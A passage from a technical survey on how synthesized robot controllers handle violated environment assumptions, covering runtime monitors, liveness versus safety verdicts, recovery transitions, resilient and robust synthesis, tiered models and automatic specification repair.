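They suggest starting with the per-plan monitor and switching to the per-domain one once it is ready. The last two rows depend on DejaVu, the library that turns the formulas into running monitors, so the crossover point might be different with another library.

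### Monitoring the model used in a verification

A proof can also depend on environment assumptions built into the verification tool's model. Model checking, for example, explores every behaviour of a program in a model of its environment. Leaving behaviour that the designer considers unrealistic out of the model gives the tool less to explore, but the result does not cover that behaviour.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, generate both the model and a monitor from a single description of the environment. They write this description as a "trace expression", a notation for sets of event sequences that can describe some sets LTL cannot. Their example is a cruise-control program that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating.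 They wanted to verify that if the program ever believes the road is safe, from then on it always eventually believes either that the road is safe or that the car is braking.

With a model that allowed every combination of the four facts, the proof took about half an hour and explored 4,906 states. Ferrando and colleagues then added the assumptions that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. With these assumptions, the proof took 8 minutes 22 seconds and explored 1,677 states.

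To show the risk, they changed the program so that it no longer overrides the driver. The property then holds in the restricted model, which excludes drivers who keep accelerating in unsafe conditions, but fails in the unrestricted model, where such a driver prevents the car from ever braking. A car running the verified program could therefore crash in a driving simulator. When the simulated driver accelerated unsafely, the monitor logged an error identifying the event that the model did not allow.

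Using one source for the model and the monitor prevents a designer from updating one and forgetting the other. The translation from the trace expression to the model could still be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on the cruise control but had not proved it correct. They also note that a violation may be harmless, for example when a driver touches both pedals. If the monitor raises an alarm during testing, the designer can revise the assumptions and repeat the proof. For alarms after deployment, they recommend passing control to a human or a fail-safe system. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds an easier language for describing the environment and applies the method to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

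### Why some violations are undetectable

All of these monitors check conditions whose failure shows after finitely many steps. To describe what happens with other conditions, researchers in runtime verification, the study of such monitors, use three verdicts. After a finite run, a property is:

- *true* if every infinite continuation of the run satisfies it
- *false* if no infinite continuation satisfies it
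- *undecided* if some continuations satisfy it and others do not

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against evaluating the assumption only on the steps so far, even though a robot's run eventually ends, because those steps are the beginning of a longer behaviour. If the Aisle is blocked at the latest step, "the Aisle is clear at some later step" would be false on the finite record, although the obstacle may leave a second later.

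The three verdicts depend on the form of the assumption:

| Assumption | When the verdict becomes true | When the verdict becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| □(Aisle clear) | Never | When the Aisle is first blocked |
| ◇(Aisle clear) | When the Aisle is first clear | Never |
| □◇(Aisle clear) | Never | Never |

The last row never receives a verdict, however long the run, because any finite run can continue in a way that makes □◇(Aisle clear) true or in a way that makes it false. The assumption is true if the aisle is clear at every later step and false if the aisle is blocked at every later step. By definition, any finite run can be extended to satisfy a liveness assumption, so no such assumption can receive the verdict false.

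Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, note that a program can generate a monitor for a property that is not fully checkable, but that the monitor may reach a state from which it can never give a verdict. A monitor for □◇(Aisle clear) starts in such a state. If an assumption combines □◇(Aisle clear) with a safety condition, the monitor can still report a violation of the safety condition. Meng and Kress-Gazit's monitor in effect does this, since it checks the safety assumptions and ignores the recurring ones.

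For other LTL formulas, even the available verdicts can be hard to compute. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that computing them exactly is PSPACE-complete and gives a polynomial-time version that does not recognise every formula that is true or false on all traces. GR(1) safety assumptions avoid the problem because each step can be checked on its own.

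Under strict semantics, a violated liveness assumption, which cannot be detected during execution, is less dangerous than a violated safety assumption because the controller must still meet its safety guarantees. Only a violated safety assumption can release the controller from collision avoidance, and a monitor with complete observations can detect that violation.

### Deadlines

A deadline turns a liveness assumption into a stronger, refutable one, as the limit on failed attempts at move_1 did for fairness. For example, eleven blocked steps in a row refute "whenever the Aisle is blocked, it is clear within ten steps". Let c be a counter that the robot increases by one at each blocked step and resets to zero when the Aisle is clear. The assumption then fits the GR(1) form:

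□(c = 10 → ○ Aisle clear)

Meng and Kress-Gazit's monitor could check this formula without changes. The counter takes eleven values, so it needs four yes-or-no variables, which can multiply the number of states in the synthesis game by sixteen.

The monitor now reports a permanent blockage at the eleventh step, but it also reports some blockages that would have cleared by themselves. Suppose a blocked Aisle has a 30% chance of clearing at each step, regardless of how long it has been blocked. The probability that it is still blocked after ten more steps is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so a robot that meets 50 blockages a day would raise about 10 false alarms a week. With a deadline of twenty steps, the probability falls to 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, and the robot would raise about one false alarm every 25 days. However, it would also wait ten steps longer before reporting an abandoned pallet.

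Real blockages are less regular than this. If most obstacles are people walking through and a few are pallets left over lunch, no deadline short enough to be useful will distinguish those pallets from abandoned ones. It is better to base the deadline on records of past blockages than on a guess at their average length.

Even when an alarm is false because the Aisle would have cleared eventually, the ten-step assumption has failed. This matters if the designer has added that assumption to the specification. One false safety assumption cancels every guarantee, so if an obstacle stayed for eleven steps, the controller would no longer have to avoid collisions. The same obstacle would not violate □◇(Aisle clear). If the designer replaced this liveness assumption with the deadline, they would get an alarm but lose the protection that strict semantics gives a waiting robot.

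The designer can avoid this loss by synthesizing the controller under the assumption □◇(Aisle clear) and using the deadline only in the monitor. An alarm then means that waiting is no longer sensible, but the collision guarantee still holds. The specification needs the deadline only if the guarantee itself contains one, such as delivery within 50 steps. □◇(Aisle clear) can't support such a guarantee because it allows the obstacle to stay for any finite time.

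The program that supervises each journey of Fichtner and colleagues' office robot has several possible outcomes, including a blocked path, a closed door, stalled motors and a timeout. A timeout gives less information than the other three. The robot may have stopped because of a person, a bump in the floor or an error about its own position, so the high-level controller has to infer the most likely cause before choosing a remedy.

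### Hidden state and traces outside the model

So far the monitor has received every variable in the assumption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists four reasons why engineers cannot directly monitor every property they have verified: hidden physical states, dependence on future behaviour, missing information, and checks that take too long for the system's timing.

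Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, use a model of the system to infer what the monitor cannot observe. Given the observations so far, the monitor considers every run of the model that fits them. It maintains two belief states, one for the runs that satisfy the monitored property and one for the runs that violate it, and updates both with each new observation. The verdict depends on which of them are empty:

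| Some fitting run satisfies the property | Some fitting run violates it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Yes | No | True under the assumption |
| No | Yes | False under the assumption |
| No | No | Out of model |

The time needed to process each observation depends on the size of the model and the property, and does not grow with the length of the run.

The fourth verdict means that no run of the model could have produced these observations, so the model is wrong. Cimatti and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, which also used a model to reach verdicts sooner but gave undefined output if the system departed from the model.

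In the simplest example from Cimatti and colleagues, the property is that an event p never happens, and the model assumes that p happens at most once. Let p be the obstacle entering the Aisle. When the obstacle first enters, the monitor reports false. An ordinary monitor would then report false forever, so Cimatti and colleagues let a user or program reset it. After a reset, the monitor evaluates the property from the current step on but keeps the record of earlier steps. It then reports true, because the model allows no second entry. If the obstacle does enter again, the verdict changes to out of model.

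A robot that relied on the "true" verdict could have been driving into the Aisle when the obstacle came back. A verdict reached under an assumption A is a claim that S holds if A holds (A → S), and the verdict can be wrong while the observations still fit the model.

The same method can monitor an environment assumption directly. If the assumption serves as the model and the monitored property is "true", the only possible verdicts are "true" and "out of model". The monitor returns "out of model" exactly when the observations are inconsistent with the assumption. In the office example, this can happen during the safe plan *go*, *look*, *drop*, but never during *go*, *drop*, because that plan gives the monitor nothing to observe.

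A monitor that has a model of the system can also detect a violation earlier. Cimatti and colleagues simulated a factory line in which bottles pass through three positions and receive one ingredient at each of the first two. A fault that no sensor reports can make a filling operation fail. The monitors checked that any bottle at the third position contained both ingredients. In one run, the fault occurred at step 4. The monitor with the factory model reported a violation at step 6, while the bottle was still at the first position, because in the model a bottle that misses an ingredient never receives it later. The monitor without the model reported it at step 10, when the bottle had reached the third position.

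Some assumptions make a liveness property refutable. Cimatti and colleagues generated monitors for 55 common LTL patterns, with and without the assumption that a certain condition s becomes true at most twice. An ordinary monitor can never reach a verdict on the pattern "every p is eventually followed by s". With the assumption, the monitor can report a violation if p occurs after s has become true and then false twice. The assumption made eight of the patterns monitorable. In the warehouse, if only staff clear the Aisle, and at most twice per shift, a third blockage will last for the rest of the shift, and the robot can report it immediately.

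Such conclusions depend on the added assumption, which the monitor may be unable to check. Cimatti and colleagues mention an engineer who judges whether a device has started correctly from a light that blinks and then becomes steady. This works only if the light is not broken. The monitor would return the out-of-model verdict for a broken light only if the light did something that no working device does.

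### Alarms that come too late

Even a monitor that detects a violation immediately may detect it too late for the task to be repaired. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's example, the obstacle might move into the Aisle when the robot is already there. The monitor compares the same values of ψ and raises the same alarm as when the robot was in Assembly. But the robot and the obstacle are now in the same region, which the specification forbids, and Meng and Kress-Gazit note that no new skill can repair a task whose current state already breaks a safety guarantee.

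The two cases differ in the robot's position, so a designer cannot tell from the monitor's formula alone whether an alarm will be in time. An alarm is in time if some controller can still achieve the guarantees from the state in which the violation leaves the robot, under an assumption weak enough to allow the violation. For GR(1) specifications, the designer can use the synthesis algorithm to compute the set of states from which this is possible and check whether a violation could leave the robot outside it.

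Detection may leave little time to respond. The cruise control monitor logged its error when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions, which is the event that can cause the crash. An engineer could get more warning by monitoring an earlier sign, such as an obstacle approaching the boundary between the Walkway and the Aisle. Many obstacles that approach the boundary will never cross it, so the earlier warning brings false alarms, as a short deadline does. The factory monitor gained its four steps of warning without these false alarms because the early sign, a bottle with a missing ingredient, made the later failure certain within the model.

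Stopping at the alarm can also leave a robot unable to continue. When the cup held by the Stretch robot became empty, the robot halted halfway through a skill, in a region where none of its existing skills began. It could not finish the interrupted skill either, because another rule barred it from taking an empty cup into the assembly area. The robot could continue only after a repair procedure supplied new skills.

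To deal with irreversible steps, De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish "brave" from "cautious" execution. A brave robot performs the first action its program allows. In the block-stacking example, the program allowed either "rome" or "paris", but no block had a "p". A brave robot would have started on "paris" and failed without trying "rome". A cautious robot performs an action only after confirming that the rest of the program can be completed.

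This check protects the robot from dead ends that its model already contains. It assumes that nobody interferes after the action, so a disturbance one step later can still leave the robot unable to finish. A cautious robot in Assembly would therefore still enter the Aisle while the obstacle stood in the Walkway, because in its model the obstacle never moves. The check also cannot handle programs whose later steps depend on what the robot will sense, because those results do not exist yet.

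## Controllers built to tolerate a violation

A monitor can stop a robot as soon as an assumption fails, but if the fault lasts only one step, stopping may do more harm than the fault. Designers can instead build the controller in advance to tolerate some violations. The specification A → S guarantees nothing once A is false, so each of these designs adds a guarantee about the rest of the run.

### Two requests at once

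Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, give a small example of what A → S permits. A controller shares one resource between two clients. The inputs r₁ and r₂ are their requests, and the outputs g₁ and g₂ are the controller's grants:

A = □¬(r₁ ∧ r₂)

S = □¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∧ □(r₁ → ○g₁) ∧ □(r₂ → ○g₂)

The specification assumes that the clients never send requests at the same time. It requires the controller to grant each request at the next step and never to grant two at once. Without this assumption, the specification is unrealizable, because two simultaneous requests would need two simultaneous grants.

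One controller that satisfies A → S works normally until both requests arrive together, then never grants anything again. It also satisfies the specification under strict semantics, because A fails one step before S does. A one-step glitch, such as a bit flipped by radiation, can therefore shut both clients out permanently. Another controller grants one of the two requests, drops the other and then continues normally, so it breaks S once, but the specification does not make a synthesis tool prefer it to the first.

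### Weakening the assumption in advance

The simplest precaution is to delete an assumption and run synthesis again. If the specification is still realizable, the new controller satisfies it whether or not the assumption holds. In their survey of how synthesis handles assumptions, Bloem and colleagues expect this to work only rarely, because designers typically add an assumption only when they need it.

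They also describe a finer method by Topcu and colleagues, which weakens the safety assumptions as far as GR(1) synthesis allows without extra output variables. In the one-route game, for example, the method can replace □(Aisle clear) with □(Aisle blocked → ○ Aisle clear), and the specification remains realizable. The new controller achieves all of S even if the obstacle enters the Aisle for one step at a time.

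If the environment violates the original assumption A, the claim A′ → S still holds, where A′ is the weaker assumption. This method doesn't work in the two-request example, because every collision forces the controller to break a guarantee.

### Recovery transitions

The controllers of Kress-Gazit and colleagues have no transitions for inputs that the environment assumptions exclude. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) adds recovery transitions for some of these inputs, so that the robot can continue towards its goals after a violation whenever possible. According to Bloem and colleagues, a recovery transition must leave the controller able to satisfy its guarantees completely if the environment starts to satisfy its assumptions again.

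In the synthesis game, this condition concerns the winning set W. For each controller state and each input that the assumptions exclude, a program can look for outputs that obey the safety guarantees and lead to a state in W. If it finds any, it adds the transition. Otherwise, the controller still has no transition for that input.

In the one-route game under the assumption □(Aisle clear), recovery transitions exist for every position. If the obstacle enters the Aisle while the robot is in Assembly, the robot can stay where it is. Staying breaks no safety guarantee, and the robot can still win if the assumption holds from then on, because the Aisle will be clear at the next step. If the robot is in the Aisle when the obstacle arrives, it can move on to Loading in the same step.

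The example from Meng and Kress-Gazit has no recovery transitions. Once the obstacle has moved into the Aisle, the robot can wait safely in Assembly. However, the static-obstacle assumption does not require an obstacle to leave, so the robot may never reach Loading, and waiting is not a winning move. The two-request controller has no recovery transition either, because after a collision it still has to issue two grants that it must not issue together.

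If a recovery transition exists, the controller still guarantees S for the whole run, including the step with the violation, provided that the assumptions hold from then on. If none exists, the violation ends the guarantee. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats temporary violations separately from long-lasting ones that make the specification unrealizable. An obstacle that parks in the Aisle is a long-lasting violation, and the robot then needs a new skill or a new assumption.

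### k-resilience

When designers add recovery transitions to a finished controller, the controller may already have wasted the time it would need to recover. *Rapid recovery for systems with scarce faults* (Huang, Peled and colleagues) instead makes recovery an objective of the game. Under its definition, a system is k-resilient if it can recover rapidly from blocks of up to k faults, infinitely many times, provided that a short fault-free period separates each block from the next.

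Ehlers and Topcu adapted this idea to GR(1) specifications. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, the controller must satisfy its guarantees if at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods and those periods are long enough for it to recover. Ehlers and Topcu rewrite the specification so that a standard GR(1) synthesizer can find such a controller.

For a case with k = 1, keep the one-route game and the assumption □(Aisle clear), and add a deadline. Each time the robot arrives in Loading, it must go to Assembly and be back within five steps. An undisturbed trip takes four. Under the assumption, a controller that always sets off at once is correct, and so is one that idles for a step in Assembly on every trip. A violation separates them:

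| Controller and blocked steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, none | Loading | Aisle | Assembly | Aisle | Loading | | |
| Prompt, step 3 | Loading | Aisle | Assembly | Assembly | Aisle | Loading | |
| Idling, step 4 | Loading | Aisle | Assembly | Assembly | Assembly | Aisle | Loading (late) |
| Prompt, steps 1 and 4 | Loading | Loading | Aisle | Assembly | Assembly | Aisle | Loading (late) |

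The prompt controller still has a spare step when the obstacle appears. The idling controller has already used its spare step, so no recovery transition can get the robot to Loading in time. A tool that synthesizes for 1-resilience must therefore reject the idling controller, although both controllers satisfy A → S.

The prompt controller misses its deadline only if the robot is delayed twice in the same trip. A blocked step delays the robot only when the robot is waiting at one end, and two such delays in one trip are never more than three steps apart. The controller therefore always meets its deadline if at least three clear steps separate any two blocked ones.

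The remaining claim is again an implication with all of S on the right, but the assumption on the left is weaker, requiring only that at least three clear steps lie between blocked ones. This assumption is a safety property, so a monitor can detect its violation by counting steps. The user needs to know the required number of clear steps as well as k, because the guarantee lapses entirely if a second violation comes too soon.

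Some specifications force the designer to choose which assumption violations the controller will tolerate. Suppose the robot can travel through the Aisle or by a lift, has to choose before it can observe either, and has no time to turn back. A controller that always takes the lift tolerates any blockage of the Aisle but not a broken lift, and one that always uses the Aisle tolerates the reverse. Ehlers and Topcu's method presents all such choices to the designer, leaving out any that another choice matches or beats on every assumption. The designer can then decide whether the lift or the Aisle is more reliable, which synthesis cannot determine.

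### Robust synthesis

Weaker assumptions, recovery transitions and k-resilience preserve all of S, which is impossible when a violation makes some failure unavoidable. Robust synthesis instead limits the failure. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues call a system robust if finitely many violations of its safety assumptions lead to only finitely many violations of its safety guarantees. By this definition, the two-request controller that drops a single request is robust, but the one that stops granting is not if the clients keep sending requests.

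They added this requirement to RATSY, a tool for analysing and synthesizing GR(1) specifications. The method introduces two variables. The variable okₑ is false when the environment violates a safety assumption, and okₛ is false when the controller violates a safety guarantee. Robustness then becomes:

□◇¬okₛ → □◇¬okₑ

The controller may make errors infinitely often only if the environment does.

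This formula has the same form as the ordinary goal of a GR(1) game. A counter x steps through the recurring assumptions, moving on each time the current one comes true, and returns to 0 after a full round. A counter y does the same for the recurring guarantees. The ordinary goal is then □◇(x = 0) → □◇(y = 0). Game theorists call this kind of condition a Streett pair. A correct controller must therefore win a game with one pair, and a robust controller must win a game with two.

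The second pair makes the game harder because the controller must satisfy both conditions. If the environment never errs again, the controller has to keep working towards its recurring guarantees while making only finitely many errors of its own. The algorithm solves a game for one pair inside every round of the computation for the other, and the resulting controller needs an extra bit of memory to record which pair to work on next.

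Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues measured the cost on versions of the arbiter with more clients, giving the controller's size in lines of the hardware language Verilog:

| Clients | Time, ordinary | Time, robust | Size, ordinary | Size, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s | 85 | 501 |
| 5 | 0.18 s | 11.13 s | 324 | 5,614 |
| 10 | 0.81 s | 58 minutes | 1,072 | 90,215 |
| 15 | 3.30 s | 7.3 hours | 2,215 | 6.2 million |

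The robust controllers behaved well in simulation. In most practical cases they recovered from an environment error after making one error or none.

That is better than the definition requires. After a violation, it requires only that the controller's safety errors eventually stop if the environment's errors stop. It sets no limit on how long this takes, so a controller that ignored a thousand requests after each collision would still be robust. A monitor also cannot refute the claim, because it is a liveness property. A designer who wants a checkable guarantee can bound the recovery, for instance by requiring that the controller make no error more than ten steps after the latest collision.

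### Matching the failure to the violation

Counting a controller's errors gives a finer ranking than checking only whether the number of errors is finite. For safety properties, Bloem and colleagues suggest counting the time steps in which assumptions and guarantees fail. Synthesis can then minimise the worst-case ratio of guarantee failures to assumption failures. This ratio is one for a two-request controller that drops one request per collision, and unbounded for the controller that stops granting requests.

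A liveness violation does not occur at a particular time step, so *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, by Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, instead counts how many assumptions and guarantees a run violates. Its example is a variant of the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two chopsticks to eat. A scheduler decides who eats. It may assume that an eating philosopher eventually loses her appetite, and it must ensure that every hungry philosopher eventually eats.

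Now suppose that one philosopher stays hungry forever. Three schedulers, all of which satisfy A → S, leave different numbers of the others to starve:

| Scheduler | Philosophers who starve |
|---|---|
| Lets one philosopher eat at a time | 4 |
| Lets a fixed pair eat until neither is hungry | 3 |
| Lets a pair eat and replaces each of them as soon as she has finished | 2 |

Given this specification, RATSY's ordinary algorithm produced a scheduler that starved three philosophers. To obtain the best scheduler in the table, the designer can add a second requirement that, if at least four of the five assumptions are true, at most two philosophers may starve and all the safety guarantees must still hold, such as never letting neighbours eat at the same time. The scheduler can never detect that a philosopher will stay hungry forever, so it has to behave this way from the start and cannot switch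 to a special mode after the failure.

One such requirement may not be enough. With seven philosophers, a scheduler that lets two eat at a time and one that lets three eat at a time can satisfy the same requirement for a single insatiable philosopher. When two philosophers are insatiable, the two-at-a-time scheduler can leave five others to starve and the three-at-a-time scheduler only four, so the designer needs a further requirement to distinguish the two schedulers. Each requirement adds another implication to the game. In the running-time bound that Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues prove for their algorithm, the exponent on the number of states grows with the number of implications.

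Controllers built to tolerate a violation specify the minimum number of guarantees that will still hold for each number of assumptions that fail. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) combines this with the requirement that a system recover from temporary safety violations with as few errors as possible, and gives a synthesis procedure for GR(1) specifications.

### Degrees of truth and adaptive strategies

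The designer can also leave the specification as it is and change the logic. Robust LTL, which Tabuada and Neider introduced, replaces true and false with five values. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, explain them for the formula □p:

| Value of □p | p is true |
|---|---|
| 1111 | at every step |
| 0111 | at every step from some point on |
| 0011 | infinitely often |
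| 0001 | at least once |
| 0000 | never |

Only 1111 counts as fully true. An implication from A to S is fully true if the value of S is at least as high as the value of A. If two clients send simultaneous requests only a few times, the assumption has the value 0111, so the controller's guarantees must also hold from some point on. This rules out the controller that stops granting. If simultaneous requests never stop but infinitely many steps have none, the guarantees need only the value 0011.

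An algorithm that computes a controller for such a specification usually looks for the highest value the controller can guarantee against a worst-case environment. Nayak and colleagues object that the resulting controller need not do better when the environment allows it. In one of their games, the controller should keep p true as much as possible. An environment that plays well can trap the controller in a region where p can be true infinitely often but cannot stay true forever. If the environment makes a bad move first, the controller can reach a state where p stays true forever. A strategy designed for the worst case may instead return to the start, where the environment can trap the controller again.

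An adaptive strategy uses such opportunities. Automata monitor the run for bad moves by the environment, and the strategy changes course whenever it can secure a higher value. It does this after any sequence of moves, including one it would not have produced. The claim is that, after a violation, the controller secures the highest value that any strategy could still force from there. This value depends on the situation and may be the lowest of the five.

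A strongly adaptive strategy also gives the environment as many opportunities as possible to make a bad move. Such a strategy does not always exist, but Nayak and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one if it does. Computing either kind of strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTL synthesis.

### Disturbances to the robot's own actions

Sometimes the robot's own action has an unexpected result, as when it decides to drive into the Aisle and its wheels slip. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, model this with disturbance edges, which Dallal, Neider and Tabuada had introduced as an extension of the game graph. A disturbance edge leads from a state where the controller chooses a move to a state that the move may reach by mistake.

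The environment does not choose when a disturbance happens. If it did, it could cause disturbances at will and violate the specification that way. The model treats them as rare events and assumes nothing about how often they occur. Controllers then differ in how many they can survive. Neider and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, whose father keeps asking her to fetch water in a clay jug:

- If Alice goes herself, nothing can go wrong.
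- If she sends her brother Bob, their father may get angry with her, which she can bear any finite number of times.
- If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may break the jug, and a single accident is a disaster.

A strategy is k-resilient in their sense if it wins every play with fewer than k disturbances, so an ordinary winning strategy is 1-resilient and tolerates none. (Ehlers and Topcu's k is instead the number of violations tolerated.) Sending Charlie is 1-resilient. Sending Bob is ω-resilient, meaning it withstands any finite number of disturbances, and going herself is (ω + 1)-resilient, meaning it withstands even infinitely many.

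A state's resilience is the highest resilience that any strategy can achieve from it. If a disturbance edge leads directly from a winning state to a losing one, the winning state's resilience is 1. In a pure safety task, a controller can avoid harmful disturbance edges throughout a run. To reach a recurring goal, however, it may have to risk one.

The algorithm computes the resilience of every state, and a strategy that achieves it, by calling a solver for ordinary games a number of times linear in the size of the graph. The resulting strategies need no more memory than ordinary strategies. Computing resilience therefore takes little computation compared with solving the two-pair games of robust synthesis.

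After a disturbance, all of S remains in force as long as the number of disturbances stays below the limit. The robot can count them by comparing the state it reaches with the one the strategy prescribed, since a disturbance matters only if the two differ. The limit depends on the disturbance edges, which somebody has to supply. If nobody thought of a slip from Assembly into the Walkway, the algorithm will compute a resilience that doesn't account for it.

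### Stacks of models

The controllers described so far rely on a single model of the environment. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments* (2015), use several at once. Each tier of their stack pairs a model with a guarantee. Higher tiers exclude more of what might go wrong and guarantee more in return. In their example, a robot patrols five regions of a city, where it may collect rewards or suffer damage, and one particular reward matters most:

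| Tier | What the model assumes | What the controller guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each region gives its reward predictably | The main reward and another one, again and again |
| 3 | Region 1 gives some other reward at most five times in a row | The main reward within seven actions |
| 2 | The robot always arrives where it intends to, and repeated visits to region 1 keep yielding the main reward | The main reward and a return to base, again and again |
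| 1 | The robot may end up in a neighbouring region | No damage of the most serious kind |

The synthesizer works from the bottom tier up. It restricts each controller to behaviour that the controller below it also allows, so if a higher tier's model is false, the robot has not already done something that the lower tier would have ruled out. It also adds a transition to an exception state for every event that a tier's model excludes. The controller therefore detects violations itself, and the software that runs it can identify which tier has failed. For the patrol robot, the four tiers together gave a state machine with 2,427 states, which a laptop computed in about three seconds.

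D'Ippolito and colleagues describe a run in which all four tiers fail. The robot goes to region 1 and receives the wrong reward, which tier 4 excludes. It keeps trying, and after too many wrong rewards in a row the software disables tier 3. Then the robot sets off for region 1 and arrives in region 3, so tier 2 fails as well. It still avoids going anywhere that is dangerous according to its least idealised model, until it suffers serious damage in region 2 that this model does not predict, after which the stack guarantees nothing.

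The tiers do not have to fail in order. If the robot slips into the wrong region while all of them are active, the software disables tiers 2, 3 and 4 together, because the higher models also assume reliable movement.

After each violation, the robot still has a guarantee that the designer wrote in advance, under an assumption that the observations have not yet contradicted. A user can therefore learn exactly which guarantees no longer hold. Tier 2 relies on a liveness assumption, so wrong rewards never disable it. Tier 3 adds a deadline, and its limit of five gives an early warning without cancelling the guarantees below it. However, if region 1 has permanently run out of the main reward, the robot will keep visiting it under a tier 2 guarantee that has become useless.

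The bottom tier also restricts the tiers above it. Its controller never sends the robot toward region 3, because the robot might slip into region 4, where serious damage is possible. The higher controllers follow the same rule, so the robot avoids region 3 even when its movement is perfectly reliable.

D'Ippolito and colleagues ran a similar stack on a Nao, a small humanoid robot that recognised rewards as coloured balls that people held up when it arrived. They first gave the robot the expected rewards, then exceeded the top tier's limit on damage events. The robot switched to the lower tier without stopping and immediately went to seek repair, as that tier required.

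The software can also try to restore a tier. It estimates which states of the disabled model fit the robot's current position and recent actions, then tries to synthesize a controller that works from all of them. If it succeeds, the stronger guarantee holds again. The method does not specify when to try this. D'Ippolito and colleagues suppose that a learning program or a person has watched the rewards while the tier was disabled and found that the main one arrives within the limit again. They suggest changing the limit in tier 3 to match if a person finds that the main reward now takes longer.

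## Revising the assumptions after a violation

Recovery transitions, resilient controllers and stacks of models deal with violations that a designer prepared for before the robot set off. When something else happens, a program can revise the specification and compute a new controller while the robot waits. Most methods for this follow the same loop, which starts when a monitor reports that an assumption has failed:

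1. Relax the assumption, which means weakening it until it admits the behaviour that violated it.
2. Test whether the specification is still realizable. If it is, synthesize a new controller and continue.
3. If it is not, change something else and return to step 2.

The third step is often necessary because a relaxed assumption lets the environment do more, and the robot may then have no strategy that meets its guarantees. The program or the user can restore realizability by adding another assumption, giving the robot a new skill, or weakening a guarantee.

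### Assumptions computed from observations

Wong and colleagues designed their method partly for users who do not know what to assume. It starts with a set of candidate assumptions and updates the set whenever the robot observes something that violates it. The assumptions in the specification are therefore always consistent with what the robot has observed so far.

The method needs the user's help if the specification becomes unrealizable. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's example, the obstacle moves into the Aisle. The method would relax the static-obstacle assumption, but synthesis would fail because the robot's only skill, move_1, passes through the Aisle. The user would then have to supply the assumption that the Aisle is repeatedly free of the obstacle. The robot would then wait until the obstacle leaves and resume move_1.

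*Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) makes it easier for users without training in logic to help repair a specification. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and a trained model translates it into LTL. If the resulting specification is unrealizable, the robot interacts with the user to obtain the missing environment assumptions.

A user may know something the robot cannot sense, such as when somebody will collect the pallet in the Aisle. But the robot asks only because it cannot continue without an assumption, and a user who wants the delivery made may agree to the assumption without checking it.

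### Relaxing a single transition

Meng and Kress-Gazit automate the whole loop. When their monitor detects a violation, the program turns the observed step into a formula r, which states the value of every variable, including the robot's skill, and is therefore true of that exact step only. It then replaces the violated assumption □ψ with

□(ψ ∨ r)

In the example, leaving out the facts that follow from the others, the new assumption is:

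□[(obstacle in Walkway → ○ obstacle in Walkway) ∨ (robot in Assembly ∧ obstacle in Walkway ∧ move_1 ∧ ○ robot in Assembly ∧ ○ obstacle in Aisle)]

The obstacle may now move from the Walkway to the Aisle, but only while the robot is in Assembly and executing move_1. If the obstacle leaves the Walkway in any other circumstances, the monitor reports another violation. Wong and colleagues' method defines the exception using only the inputs, so it does not distinguish between skills.

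When the violated assumption is about one of the robot's own skills, r includes only that skill and the facts the robot can control, such as its position. If move_1 takes the robot somewhere unexpected, that outcome becomes a possible result of move_1 wherever the obstacles are, and the new controller must allow for it whenever it uses the skill.

Before synthesizing again, the program makes the current state the new initial condition and moves the robot's current goal to the front of the list. The new claim A′ → S therefore applies only to the rest of the run.

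For an obstacle that moves once, this restart matters more than the relaxation. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's robot demonstration, the specification assumes, for each region, that an obstacle in that region stays there. Suppose a stone moves from one table to another. The program relaxes the assumption about the first table but not the one about the second, so the new controller relies on the stone staying on the second table just as the old one relied on it staying on the first. Under the revised specification, the stone can never return to the first table, so the exception never applies.

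### Searching for new skills

If the relaxed specification is unrealizable, Meng and Kress-Gazit's program looks for new skills instead of asking for another assumption. A skill is a chain of transitions between states. For example, move_1 goes from Assembly to the Aisle and from the Aisle to Loading. The program alternates between two random changes to copies of existing skills:

- It picks a transition that ends in a state from which the robot can complete the task, and changes the start to a state from which it cannot.
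- It picks a transition whose start and end are both states from which the robot cannot complete the task, and changes the end to a state from which it can.

In the example, the robot can complete the task from Loading. The program takes the transition from the Aisle to Loading and changes its starting point to the Walkway, which the obstacle has just left. An earlier version of the algorithm would have produced a skill that goes from Assembly to either the Walkway or the Aisle, with no guarantee of which. Meng and Kress-Gazit remove the old transition into the Aisle, so a single change produces move_2, which goes from Assembly through the Walkway to Loading.

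For move_2 to be safe, the static-obstacle assumption must also cover the Aisle. Otherwise the obstacle could return to the Walkway while the robot is there.

The program then tries removing each suggested skill and keeps only the necessary ones. A motion planner tries to compute physical movements that implement them. If it cannot implement a skill, the program rules that skill out and searches again. If the search finds nothing, execution stops and the user receives a report.

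The new guarantee still depends on the robot executing its skills correctly. If the robot cannot reliably work out its position in the Walkway, move_2 repairs the specification, but the delivery can still fail.

### Three violations in one run

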